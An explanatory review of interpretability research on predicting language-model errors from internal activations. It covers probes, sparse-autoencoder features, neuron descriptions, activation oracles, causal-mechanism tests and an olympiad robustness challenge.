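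Rescuing an attempt that is going wrong has proved much harder. In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) had Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters pause and ask a question about their own reasoning, which a second copy of the model answered. A probe used the activations before and after the question to predict whether the attempt would succeed, and the researchers stepped in only when it predicted a low chance of success. The help was as likely to spoil a right attempt as to rescue a wrong one. Kirin also tried several ways to steer Ouro-RLTT towards better answers, and none worked.

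The information needed for a rescue may still be there. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) copied activations from single tokens of a chain of thought into a run in which the same model had to answer immediately. On average, 17% of the copied states made Llama 3.1 8B answer correctly, and 28% made Qwen 2.5 7B do so. Some of these useful states came from chains that ended in a wrong answer. Probes identified the useful states with an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen across 25 tasks.

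The arithmetic probes left open whether a model can hold a right answer that it fails to use. These results suggest that it sometimes can, and not only in arithmetic. But many of the 25 tasks offer only two or three options, so some copied states would have given the right answer by luck. The probes also transferred poorly between arithmetic and other kinds of task, with AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.63 for Llama, so a detector trained on arithmetic would be of little use for legal questions.

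Waiting longer makes predictions from activations more accurate but less useful. Once Ouro-RLTT had finished four responses to a puzzle, Kirin could predict which were right from how much they agreed, their length, their confidence and facts about the puzzle. The early probe added nothing measurable to that prediction, so its only advantage was that it came sooner.

Measurements taken while a model answers cannot help someone who has to choose before it starts, such as a developer picking an effort level or an accounting firm deciding which jobs to hand over. That choice still depends on a forecast from the question or the kind of task, and chance affects each result more when the model reasons at length. The studies with the longest reasoning used open models of at most 70 billion parameters, so it is unknown how well such forecasts work for the leading models of 2026.

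## Do named features reveal more than a trained probe?

A probe can estimate a 30% chance that an answer is right without showing why. If the panel beside the chat instead read "treats decimals like verse numbers", the user would know to recheck any comparison of decimals, and a developer would know which other questions to test. Features are the obvious place to look for such labels, because people can name the concepts that features respond to.

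Named features might also improve the predictions. Ordinary probes often fail on new kinds of question, but if a model had one feature for "I don't know this", a predictor built on that feature alone might transfer better. Researchers can list a model's features without collecting graded answers, so they might find a weakness that nobody had thought to test for.

### How features get their names

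Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so most researchers look for features with a sparse autoencoder. Its encoder multiplies the activations by a table of weights to get a strength for each of many thousands of features, and sets every strength below a threshold to zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activations by adding up the directions of the remaining features, each multiplied by its strength. Training adjusts both parts to make this total as small as possible:

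loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of active features)

Here x is the original activations, x̂ is the rebuilt version, and λ is the price of each active feature.

Suppose a toy model has two activations, 3 and 4, and the autoencoder has features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activations exactly as 3 times (1, 0) plus 4 times (0, 1), or as 5 times (0.6, 0.8). If λ, the penalty for each active feature, is 1, the losses are 2 and 1, so training favours the single feature. If the activations are 3 and 4.2, the single feature can only rebuild them as about 3.10 and 4.13, but its loss is 1.01, so training still favours it over the exact version with two features.

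Real sparse autoencoders work the same way at a larger scale. One that Google DeepMind released for its open model Gemma 2 9B splits a layer's activations into about 131,000 features, of which roughly 114 are active on a typical token.

Researchers use language models to name features because 131,000 are too many to name by hand. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the usual procedure in 2025. They show a language model passages where a feature is strongly active, weakly active and silent, and ask it to describe what activates the feature. Then they ask a model to use this description to estimate how active the feature will be on new passages. The feature's interpretability score is the rank correlation between these estimates and the real values.

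An autoencoder can get a good average score even if its few most frequently active features make no sense to anyone. This could happen if most of its features responded only to particular pairs of words, which would make them easy to describe. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend giving more weight to features that are active more often.

The description of a single feature can also be wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a feature in Gemma 2 9B that picked out Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989, although its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A dashboard that showed this label would confuse its users even though the feature works.

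A more basic doubt is whether these features are the ones the model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four leading designs on artificial data built from known features. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of those features but still accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well using the wrong features.

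Some researchers name neurons directly. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) published a description of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, written by an explainer model they had trained for the purpose. The descriptions scored about as well as a human expert's on automated measures. In November 2026 Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing the insides of models, announced a collection of 8.6 million neurons from nine models.

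### Decimals and Bible verses

Transluce, the non-profit laboratory where Choi and colleagues work, used their descriptions in Monitor, a tool it released in October 2024. Monitor is the closest thing researchers have built so far to the imagined dashboard. A user chats with Llama 3.1 8B, sees groups of active neurons with their descriptions, and can switch a group off to see how the answer changes.

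Transluce's main example was a well-known mistake in which language models often say that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8. Monitor displayed neurons for Bible verses and dates, which suggests an explanation, since verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8 and September 11 comes after September 8.

Transluce tested the idea on 1,280 such comparisons. Llama got 55% of them right, barely better than chance. With 500 Bible-verse neurons switched off, it got 76% right. Switching off random neurons instead left the score between 54% and 57%, so the gain came from the choice of neurons and not from switching off neurons in general. Transluce also tried a combined intervention that went beyond the Bible-verse neurons, and reported a score of 79% in a table but 77% in the text. The margin of error with 1,280 questions is about two points, so the combination added little by either figure.

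A probe might have given low scores to decimal comparisons, but it would not have suggested why the model gets them wrong or how to fix it. The cause is still less certain than the label "Bible verses" implies, because the neurons with that label may respond to any two numbers with a punctuation mark between them. The experiment shows that these neurons contribute to the mistake, but not that the model confuses decimals with Bible verses.

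Transluce also started from a known failure. To use Monitor in advance, someone would have to notice Bible-verse neurons on a question about decimals and recognise them as a bad sign, but plenty of odd neurons are probably active on questions the model answers correctly. The Bible-verse neurons may well have been active on many of the comparisons Llama got right. If so, they identify a risky kind of question but not a wrong answer, which would be much more useful for a capability profile than for a warning about a particular answer.

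A reader who commented on *Introducing Transluce*, the laboratory's announcement, also found the cause of an error only after seeing the wrong answer. The reader had spent some time on letter-counting errors before trying Monitor. Llama had answered that "berry" contains no letter r, and in Monitor the reader found neurons for currency and Indian cities, presumably because "Rs" is short for rupees. After the reader switched them off, Llama gave the correct answer, two.

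### Familiar names and false answers

A feature that signals when a model doesn't know something would be far more useful on a dashboard than one for Bible verses, because it could apply to any question. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found features close to this in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B.

They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they dropped the names in between. They scored each feature by the difference between how often it was active on known names and on unknown names. A feature active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.85. They calculated this score separately for each of the four kinds of name and kept the feature whose lowest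 score was highest, so that a feature that worked only for films would not qualify.

The best features worked across different kinds of names. A known-name feature was active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and an unknown-name feature was active on "Wilson Brown", an invented player, and "20 Angry Men", an invented film. These features were clearest in the middle layers, around layer 9 of the smaller model. On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-name features were active more often and the known-name features less often, as expected.

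The researchers then changed the features to see whether the model uses them. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline nearly every question, including one about a famous basketball player. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights made it decline far fewer questions about unknown names. Strengthening the known-name feature made it invent an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama. A strong unknown-name feature also made the attention heads that copy facts from a name to the end of the question pay less attention to the name.

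A feature for unknown names doesn't directly predict errors, since a model can know of a person and still get a particular fact about them wrong. Ferrando and colleagues looked for one that does, using the chat version of Gemma 2B, an earlier Google model. They left out questions the model declined, read the features just before it began to answer, and searched for the one whose strength differed most between right and wrong answers for every kind of name. The best feature predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text it was active on phrases about undisclosed information, such as a statement that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation".

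This is the closest match to the panel in the opening example, because a single feature with a readable meaning gave a warning before the answer. The trivia probe in *No Answer Needed* did as well or better, but on different models and questions, so the results can't be ranked. The feature test covered only films, cities and songs, because the model declined almost every question about players.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model", which also traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, describes a similar circuit in that model. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default when a user writes to it. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them, and features for known names and known answers suppress them. Haiku therefore declines a question about a person unless it recognises something that suppresses the "can't answer" features. It declined to name the sport of Michael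 Batkin, who is not a known athlete, and answered "Basketball" for Michael Jordan. When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features in the Batkin question, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

The same circuit can explain a false answer. Haiku attributed a paper on image recognition, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who was not one of its authors. When asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it declined to answer. Karpathy's name had activated some of the known-answer features, which inhibited the "can't answer" features, even though Haiku had no particular paper to name. When the researchers suppressed the known-answer features strongly enough, Haiku declined the Karpathy question too.

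A panel built on these features would have wrongly indicated that the model knew the answer, as the trivia probe did for A. A. Milne's birth year. The strength of the features might help catch such errors, since the known-answer features were weaker for Karpathy than for Jordan, but one comparison isn't enough to set a cut-off.

The circuit is also just part of the explanation. The researchers had to push the features far beyond their normal strength to get these effects, and strengthening the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan.

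### Features against plain probes

If named features improve predictions, a predictor built on a few of them should beat an ordinary probe at least sometimes. Kantamneni and colleagues ran the broadest test of this, using 113 sets of texts with a yes-or-no question for each, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. For each set, they picked the 16 or 128 features of Gemma 2 9B that differed most between "yes" and "no" texts and trained a probe on only those features.

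Kantamneni and colleagues then compared five ordinary ways of building a predictor from the activations with a larger set that added the feature probes. For each question, they picked the method from each set that did best on practice data and tested it on new texts. With plenty of balanced data, they picked a feature probe from the larger set for 14 of the 113 questions, and the larger set did slightly worse overall. They expected features to help when examples were few, when one answer was much rarer than the other, or when some labels were wrong, but found no meaningful gain in any of these conditions.

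Features also did worse on unfamiliar inputs, where names should help most. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations of the same sentences, its AUROC fell to 0.64 because it did not activate on the French phrase at all. The description "mentions of living rooms" was accurate for the texts its makers had looked at, but it did not indicate that the feature would miss the French phrase.

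An earlier study by Anthropic researchers found a slight advantage for features. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest this may have been because the study let the feature probe use the strongest reading from anywhere in the text. When they did the same on 60 of their datasets, the feature probe did better than a plain probe limited to the last token 19.6% of the time, compared with 2.2% when both were limited to the last token. The figure fell to 8.7% when the plain probe could also weigh every token.

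Smith and colleagues reached the same conclusion on one task, detecting harmful user requests to Gemma 2 9B. A plain probe scored 0.999 on unfamiliar requests, which came from other datasets and included harmful ones disguised in new ways. The best single feature did much worse. Probes on around 20 features matched the plain probe on familiar requests but did worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

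Part of the problem is that the autoencoder discards useful information. When Smith and colleagues fitted a plain probe to the rebuilt activations instead of the originals, its AUROC fell by only 0.001 or 0.002 on familiar requests, but by 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar ones. They decided to give sparse autoencoder research lower priority, while keeping the autoencoders as one tool among several.

Features did help find flaws in the data, which matters to anyone building an error predictor. While comparing harmful and harmless requests, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for telling them apart seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. They fixed the data before training the probes, and the plain probe's excellent score depends partly on that fix. Kantamneni and colleagues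 also used features to find similar flaws, including a dataset in which AI-written texts ended in a full stop more often than human ones. They could also find such flaws by checking which texts a plain probe scored highest, so features made the search easier but were not essential.

None of these questions is about whether the model will succeed. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) came closer by studying answerability, which means whether a question can be answered from the information given. For example, a prompt that states that n is 53 and v is 90 and asks for n / v is answerable, but one that gives only n and u and asks for n × t is not.

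On the passages used for training, the best single features of Gemma 2 9B were correct about 80% of the time and the plain probe about 90%. Neither was dependable on other kinds of question. Both did well on equations, and some features did well on questions about celebrities, where the probe did badly. The features did badly on a set of yes-or-no questions. These results are from layer 31, and those from layer 20 were generally worse.

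Some features worked well on the celebrity and yes-or-no questions, but they weren't the ones that stood out on the training passages. Heindrich and colleagues could find them only by searching with examples of the new questions. A developer who wanted to rely on a named feature for a new task would therefore need graded examples of that task, just as with a probe.

### Checking a step by how the model computed it

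A circuit records how features affect each other, as well as which ones are active. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov et al., 2025) tested whether this extra information helps detect mistakes by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on logical expressions, arithmetic with several operations, and GSM8K word problems.

Like the team that studied Haiku, they drew a graph of features and their connections for each step of a chain of thought. To get the features, they replaced part of every layer with a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but learns to produce the part's output from its input. They then measured properties of each graph, such as the number of active features, their average influence on the output, and how densely they were connected, and trained a classifier on these measurements to detect wrong steps. The table compares the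 classifier's AUROC with those of other methods.

| Steps from | Graph classifier | Best rival | Best plain probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical expressions | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The best rivals were measures based on the probabilities or scores the model gave to possible next tokens. The graph classifier beat all of them, by a large margin on arithmetic. The plain probes look suspiciously weak, however. Sun and colleagues' probes had detected wrong sums well by reading only the equals sign. Zhao and colleagues gave their probes the average activations over a whole step. They found this slightly better than using the last token, but averaging may weaken a signal on one particular token. The errors also differ, since many of Llama's may concern the order of operations and not the sums themselves. Still, a better-placed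 probe might have closed some of the gap.

Despite its high scores, the classifier raised too many false alarms to be practical. To catch 95% of the wrong arithmetic steps, it also had to flag 37% of the right ones. For logical expressions, where only 0.2% of steps were wrong, catching the same share meant flagging 79% of the right ones. Out of 100,000 such steps, it would catch 190 of the 200 mistakes and raise about 79,000 false alarms.

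The signs of error also differed from task to task. The classifier trained on arithmetic scored only 0.57 on word problems, below the best rival, and the one trained on word problems scored 0.55 on arithmetic. A classifier trained on all three tasks did nearly as well as the single-task classifier on arithmetic (0.91) and slightly better on word problems (0.71). Kadavath and colleagues found the same pattern with broader training data.

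The classifier made these predictions from counts and averages, without seeing which concepts were involved, so feature names played no part. The names did matter in the diagnosis that followed. When Llama had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), it correctly added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied by 7 too early and ended with 105 instead of 147. The classifier flagged the multiplication step, and the researchers traced the flag to an unusually strong feature in the last layer that is associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero and ran the step again, Llama added 14 and 7 first and got 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that had been too weak.

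Zhao and colleagues hand-picked these two repairs and don't offer them as a general method. The repairs show how a classifier could find a doubtful step and a named feature could explain it. But the method examines steps only after the model has written them, and Zhao and colleagues think it needs too much computation for routine checking. They also chose a model that does not reason at length, because searching and backtracking would make the graphs much harder to read.

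### Asking a second model what the activations mean

A feature's name is a short phrase that may not answer a user's question. Some researchers have therefore trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary sentences. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, call such a model an activation oracle. In their example, a model learns a game in which it gives hints about a secret word, "tree", without writing it. The oracle reads the model's activations and identifies both the word and the game.

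With such a tool, a developer could ask whether the model is likely to get a question wrong, and why, without first searching for the right feature. Oracles learn to use a model's activations to answer questions about texts, classify texts, and predict the words just before or after the place where the activations came from. Karvonen and colleagues found that each added kind of training improved results on tasks unlike those in training.

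The answers are still unreliable. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the public oracles for Qwen3 often gave answers too vague to be wrong, and confidently made things up when pressed for details. Many apparent successes can be explained by the oracle reconstructing nearby text from the activations, then answering as any model could after reading the conversation.

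Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to fix these problems. They trained oracles on the target model's own reasoning, using questions about what the model would write next that were hard to answer from the text so far, and supplied activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one. The oracles' score rose from 0.244 to 0.435 on a new set of tests where guessing scores zero. The researchers describe the new oracles as marginally more capable and substantially easier to use, but warn that they still hallucinate frequently.

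They also gave their oracles extra training on the chain-of-thought tasks that Ivanova and colleagues published, but the oracles consistently failed to beat simple linear probes. This is one of the most relevant tests for forecasting, and the result suggests that a system that answers in sentences has no advantage over a probe that gives a single score when the question is narrow. Bauer and colleagues think oracles are best suited to open questions, such as why a model abandoned an approach, and note that in many cases reading the chain of thought gives the same insight.

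Some of the errors come from how people read the oracle's answers. On one yes-or-no task, an oracle nearly always answered "No", so it was right 50% of the time. But it gave "Yes" a higher probability when "Yes" was correct, and ranking the cases by this probability gave an AUROC of 0.83. The trivia probe for Ministral 8B had the same problem on city questions.

For longer answers, Bauer and colleagues recommend asking the oracle several times. On the secret-word task, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When they accepted an answer only if at least eight of ten attempts agreed, 94.3% of the accepted answers were right. Only 19.4% of cases met this threshold, so a panel built this way would be blank about four times out of five.

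*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) compared five ways of estimating an oracle's confidence, on four oracles with 8 to 27 billion parameters. If the user can list the possible answers in advance, having the oracle score each one works best. Otherwise, agreement among twenty attempts gives the best-calibrated estimate, and adjusting it takes only five secret words with known answers. With a larger set of known answers, rescaling the probability of a single attempt works as well and takes a twentieth of the computation. These estimates describe how far to trust the oracle's reading of the activations, so a dashboard would need a separate figure for how far to trust the model.

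Two newer designs leave less room for made-up explanations. Natural language autoencoders, introduced by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, use one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from that description, so training penalises descriptions that leave out too much. Predictive concept decoders, from some of the Transluce researchers who worked on the neuron descriptions, first reduce the activations to a short list of concepts, which a person could inspect, and then answer questions from that list. Bauer and colleagues expect natural language autoencoders to become a better starting point for training oracles than predicting nearby words.

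Another problem with using any of these tools to forecast mistakes is that the tool may rely on its own abilities. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* points out that an oracle is itself a capable language model and can sometimes answer this way. If a developer asked one whether Llama would get a question wrong, it could work out the question from the activations and judge how hard it is, which a text classifier can do without the activations. A fair test would use questions that one model gets right and another gets wrong, as Ashuach and colleagues did for probes.

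## Does knowing the mechanism predict failures on unfamiliar inputs?

Developers need graded examples of a new kind of task before they can rely on a probe or a named feature for it. Knowing the steps a model takes when it answers correctly might remove that need, because researchers could look for the same steps when it answers a new kind of question. An answer that comes from those steps is probably right, and other answers need checking.

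This is the best case for forecasting failures from a model's internals, but it depends on two assumptions. The first is that the model has a definite method to look for, which is doubtful for arithmetic in Llama 3 8B because the model answers each sum with a different mix of heuristics. The second is that the model usually goes wrong when it stops using the method, although it could still be right by luck or by another method.

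### Transplanting one step of a solution

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, mostly on Llama 3 8B Instruct. One of their tasks uses questions such as "Does the following item cost between $3.50 and $8.00? Item: $6.25." Earlier research had found that a model can answer by checking whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper limit, then saying "yes" if both checks pass. The result of each check is a variable, a value the model works out on the way to its answer.

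The researchers first had to find where in the activations each variable sits. They ran the model on two questions and recorded the activations at the same layer and token. They then replaced one part of the first question's activations with the matching part from the second:

r_new = (I − QᵀQ) r_first + QᵀQ r_second

Here Q holds a small set of directions, QᵀQ picks out the part of the activations that lies along them, and I − QᵀQ picks out the rest. Suppose a toy model has only two activations, which are (2, 5) on the first question and (7, 1) on the second, and Q holds the direction of the first activation. The swap replaces the 2 with 7 and keeps the 5, which gives (7, 5).

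If those directions carry the lower-limit check, the swap should change the first question's answer from "yes" to "no" when the first question passes both checks and the second fails the lower one. A training procedure adjusts the directions until as many swaps as possible have the predicted effect. In Llama 3 8B, the lower-limit check appeared in layers 8 to 10 and the upper-limit check in layers 11 and 12, both at the whole-number part of the item's price.

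Once the researchers had located the variables, they could test the model on changed questions, such as prices in pounds instead of dollars. They call their main method counterfactual simulation. Suppose the limits are £3.50 and £8.00, the item costs £6.25, and the model answers "yes". If it used the known method, both checks must have passed. To test the upper-limit check, the researchers would take, for example, ten dollar questions that the model correctly answered "no" because the price was above the upper limit. They would rerun each one with the upper-limit value transplanted from the pound question. If that value clearly represents a "pass", all ten answers should change to "yes", for a score of 1.0. They would test the lower-limit check the same way.

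Suppose the model also answers "yes" for an item that costs £9.10, which is wrong. If the pound sign disturbed the upper-limit check, the transplanted value might change only four of the ten answers. The score would be 0.4, and a dashboard could flag the answer. The ten dollar questions have different prices and limits, so a value that works in all of them is probably enough to determine the answer by itself.

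The score measures how firmly a value drives the answer, not whether the value is true. If the model had firmly concluded that £9.10 is below £8.00, all ten answers would change and the wrong answer would get a perfect score. Probes that track a model's confidence have the same weakness. In some tasks, researchers can catch this mistake by working out the expected value from the question itself, but someone who can already compare the two amounts doesn't need to ask the model.

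Counterfactual simulation also works only after the model has answered, and it then needs many more runs to test that answer. The researchers' other method, value probing, can work before the model answers. They use questions the model got right to train a classifier to recognise each value of the variable, such as "pass" and "fail". The score for a new question is the highest probability the classifier gives to any value. If it gives 0.97 to "pass" and 0.03 to "fail", the score is 0.97. A split of 0.55 and 0.45 scores 0.55, which suggests that the model never determined the result of the check. Unlike an ordinary probe, neither method needs examples of wrong answers for training.

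### Five tasks and ten changes

Huang and colleagues used four tasks besides the price question. In the first, the model reads that two people were working somewhere and one of them decided to give something away, and it has to name the other person. In the second, it names the country a city is in. The third is MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. In the fourth, the model must pretend not to know the Harry Potter books when a user asks which book a passage comes from.

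For each task, the researchers chose two changes that made the model less accurate but left the method for solving the task the same. The table gives six of the ten changes. The ordinary probe reads the last token of the question. The confidence score comes from the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, and the table uses whichever of the score's four versions did best on each change.

| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing | Ordinary probe | Confidence score |
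|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: pounds for dollars | 96% → 91% | 0.856 | 0.777 | 0.627 | 0.631 |
| Names: Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.997 | 0.611 | 0.607 | 0.767 |
| Cities: labels in Japanese | 90% → 86% | 0.939 | 0.691 | 0.808 | 0.908 |
| MMLU: misleading extra option | 65% → 55% | 0.810 | 0.774 | 0.694 | 0.770 |
| Harry Potter: longer passages | 97% → 96% | 0.860 | 0.846 | 0.830 | 0.931 |
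| Harry Potter: reworded request | 97% → 92% | 0.772 | 0.649 | 0.648 | 0.739 |

Counterfactual simulation had the best AUROC on eight of the ten changes, and its average was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. Its advantage was much less consistent on familiar questions. The ordinary probe scored 0.955 on dollar prices, compared with 0.907 for counterfactual simulation, but fell to 0.627 when prices were in pounds. Value probing, which is better suited to advance warnings, was only occasionally competitive.

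The clearest evidence comes from the city task, where the researchers could vary how much the inputs changed. Each question follows two worked examples. When both examples were Vietnamese cities, the model's accuracy fell only from 90% to 89%, and the best confidence score (0.933) did as well as counterfactual simulation (0.932). When both were cities in Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the best confidence score fell to 0.739, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931. A dashboard needs this stability because its users won't know how unusual their questions are.

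Part of the gain comes from knowing where in the model to look. On the Chinese names, an ordinary probe scored 0.806 when it read the place where the model stores the relevant variable, but 0.607 when it read the last token of the question. Probes at many places in the model predicted correctness on familiar questions, but few still did when the inputs changed, and those few were mostly at places the model uses to reach its answer. A developer could use this finding to place a probe, which takes little compute, without running any transplants.

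The method depends on someone having already worked out the mechanism. For MMLU, researchers know how models pick an option by its position in the list, but not how they solve problems in law or algebra. On familiar MMLU questions, counterfactual simulation scored 0.785, compared with 0.810 for the best confidence score. Huang and colleagues argue that even partial knowledge helps, as it did with the misleading extra option. But the questions an accounting firm would ask are more like law and algebra problems than like finding the name that appears only once.

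The tests were also easier than real use in some ways. Half the answers in each test set were wrong, and the researchers removed replies that were unclear or ignored the instructions. They did not compare their methods with an outside predictor trained on the questions' text. Most of the changes were to surface features of a task, such as its currency, language or wording, while many real failures occur when a task needs a step the model has never learned.

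The largest model they tested with counterfactual simulation was Llama 2 13B, and only on familiar city questions. The method scored 0.877 on these questions, compared with 0.649 for the best confidence score. They skipped a 70-billion-parameter model because it would have taken too much computing power.

### A pattern that predicts a rule it works against

Huang and colleagues argue that only the features a model uses to make its predictions can reliably indicate its behaviour. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues found a counterexample in much smaller models in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025). They trained 270 transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, to judge strings of brackets. Each had between 53,000 and 153,000 parameters.

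A model could learn either of two rules from the training data. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many opening as closing brackets. Under the nesting rule, each closing bracket must also match an earlier opening bracket. The string (()) is valid under both rules, and (() under neither. The researchers left out strings such as ))((, which is valid only under the counting rule. All 270 models judged the familiar strings with at least 99% accuracy, so an ordinary test could not show which rule a model had learned.

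The models behaved very differently on 1,000 test strings like ))((. Sixty-six followed the counting rule perfectly, and 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time. Another 18 called a string valid whenever it began with an opening bracket, a rule that none of them had used on familiar strings. Li and colleagues suspect that this rule survived from early in training. Many of the other models fell between the counting and nesting rules.

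The researchers then tried to predict these differences from activity on familiar strings alone, by examining the models' attention heads at the end of each string. Some heads distinguished positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones, which breaks the nesting rule, from other positions. The researchers called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the relevant strings. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head mostly followed the nesting rule on the new strings. About a third of the models that followed the rule had no hierarchical head.

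On models held back for testing, the presence of such a head predicted which models followed the nesting rule with an AUROC of 0.85. A predictor based only on training settings, such as the number of layers, did better, with 0.95. But when tested on new settings, that predictor scored 0.54, about the same as guessing, while the hierarchical heads still scored 0.73. A company that trains a model with a new recipe is also working with new settings, so this result favours looking inside the model.

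Li and colleagues next tested whether the heads produce the behaviour they predict. They removed the attention patterns by forcing every head in a model to spread its attention evenly. Models whose hierarchical heads always focus on the offending positions then followed the nesting rule less closely. But most hierarchical heads switch their focus depending on the last bracket in the string. In models where heads kept switching on the new strings, removing the pattern made the models follow the rule more closely. A head can therefore be a good sign that a model follows the rule even when its attention pattern works against the rule.

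The same experiment shows a risk of identifying mechanisms on familiar inputs. Removing the attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, so a researcher who tested only those strings could easily have concluded that the heads don't matter. Removing the patterns had large effects on the new strings, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). A quarter of the heads that switched focus when given familiar strings stopped doing so when given new ones.

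The prediction was weaker in a second set of 79 models, each with about 19 million parameters, which learned to turn English statements into questions. "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" should become "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", but a model that just moves the first auxiliary verb to the front would begin with "Doesn't". Some models had a head that focused on the main verb's auxiliary, and its presence predicted whether a model had learned the correct rule with an AUROC of 0.76. The reported figures imply that classifying models by whether they had such a head was right for about 72% of them, while assuming that every model had learned the correct rule would have been right for about 67%. Disabling the heads changed almost nothing.

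The two studies predict different things, which may explain why they disagree about whether a model has to use a part for that part to be predictive. Huang and colleagues predict which answers a single model will get wrong. Li and colleagues predict which rule each of many models has learned, which is closer to a capability profile. For their purpose, a harmless side effect of learning a rule is as informative as the rule itself. But they could connect attention heads with rules only because they had dozens of similar models whose behaviour they already knew, and nobody has hundreds of versions of a leading model to compare. They also expect single heads to matter less in larger models.

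### Olympiad solutions that may not survive a change

A competition planned for 2026 applies the question to much stronger models. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. AIMO, the AI Mathematical Olympiad, is a contest for AI systems that solve olympiad-level problems. Entrants in the interpretability challenge get a problem, a model that has solved it, and a type of change to the problem, and must predict whether the model will still be right after the change. The correct prediction is "not robust" if the model fails on most of the changed versions.

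To make those versions, mathematicians rewrite each problem as a template. For example, one problem gives the three sides of a triangle and asks for the length of a segment. The template replaces the side lengths with blanks and includes a short program that calculates the answer from the numbers filled in. The organisers can then produce any number of variants and grade the answers automatically. Other changes include renaming the variables, adding irrelevant facts, moving the problem to a different setting, adding typing errors, and removing a condition so that the problem has no solution.

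Such changes can make strong models fail. GPT-5.2's accuracy on the triangle problem fell from 100% to 60% after rewording, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on another problem fell from 60% to 30% after typing errors. The organisers chose these examples to show that the changes work, so the results don't indicate how often models fail this way. Both models are also older than the leading models of December 2026.

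Štefánik and colleagues tried two simple methods on a sample of the data, using an open model with 8 billion parameters. A probe that reads the last token of the problem was right up to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier based on the model's confidence while it writes its chain of thought was right up to 69% of the time. The scores varied by about 8 and 10 percentage points between parts of the data, so the probe may be no better than guessing. The classifier needs the model's chain of thought, so it can't give a forecast before the model starts work.

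The full competition was to use 180 problems, with 30 kept secret for the final test. With at least eight models, this would give about 1,200 training cases and 240 test cases. Entrants could use weights, activations, token probabilities or any outside statistic, so the winning method need not involve interpretability. The organisers also planned to leave out unclear cases, such as when a model solves the original problem only some of the time, but real users would meet many of those.

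According to the AIMO Interpretability Challenge website, entrants will see either the highest-ranked model that passes every robustness check or the highest-ranked model that relies on a misleading pattern for each problem. If the same model usually fills the same role across problems, an entry could do well by recognising the model without learning anything about its reasoning.

The website listed October 25, 2026 as the closing date and December 11 as the workshop date. Štefánik and colleagues planned to publish the final ranking on December 1, but no final results appear to be public as of December 5. If an entry clearly beats the confidence classifier on the secret problems, that would be the best evidence so far that interpretability can forecast failures in strong reasoning models.

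### When an interpretation counts as a forecast

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that an interpretation can serve as a test of a model only if it is falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. This means that an experiment could prove it wrong, that it holds up across repeated runs and changes of data, and that it leads to correct predictions about situations nobody has tested yet.

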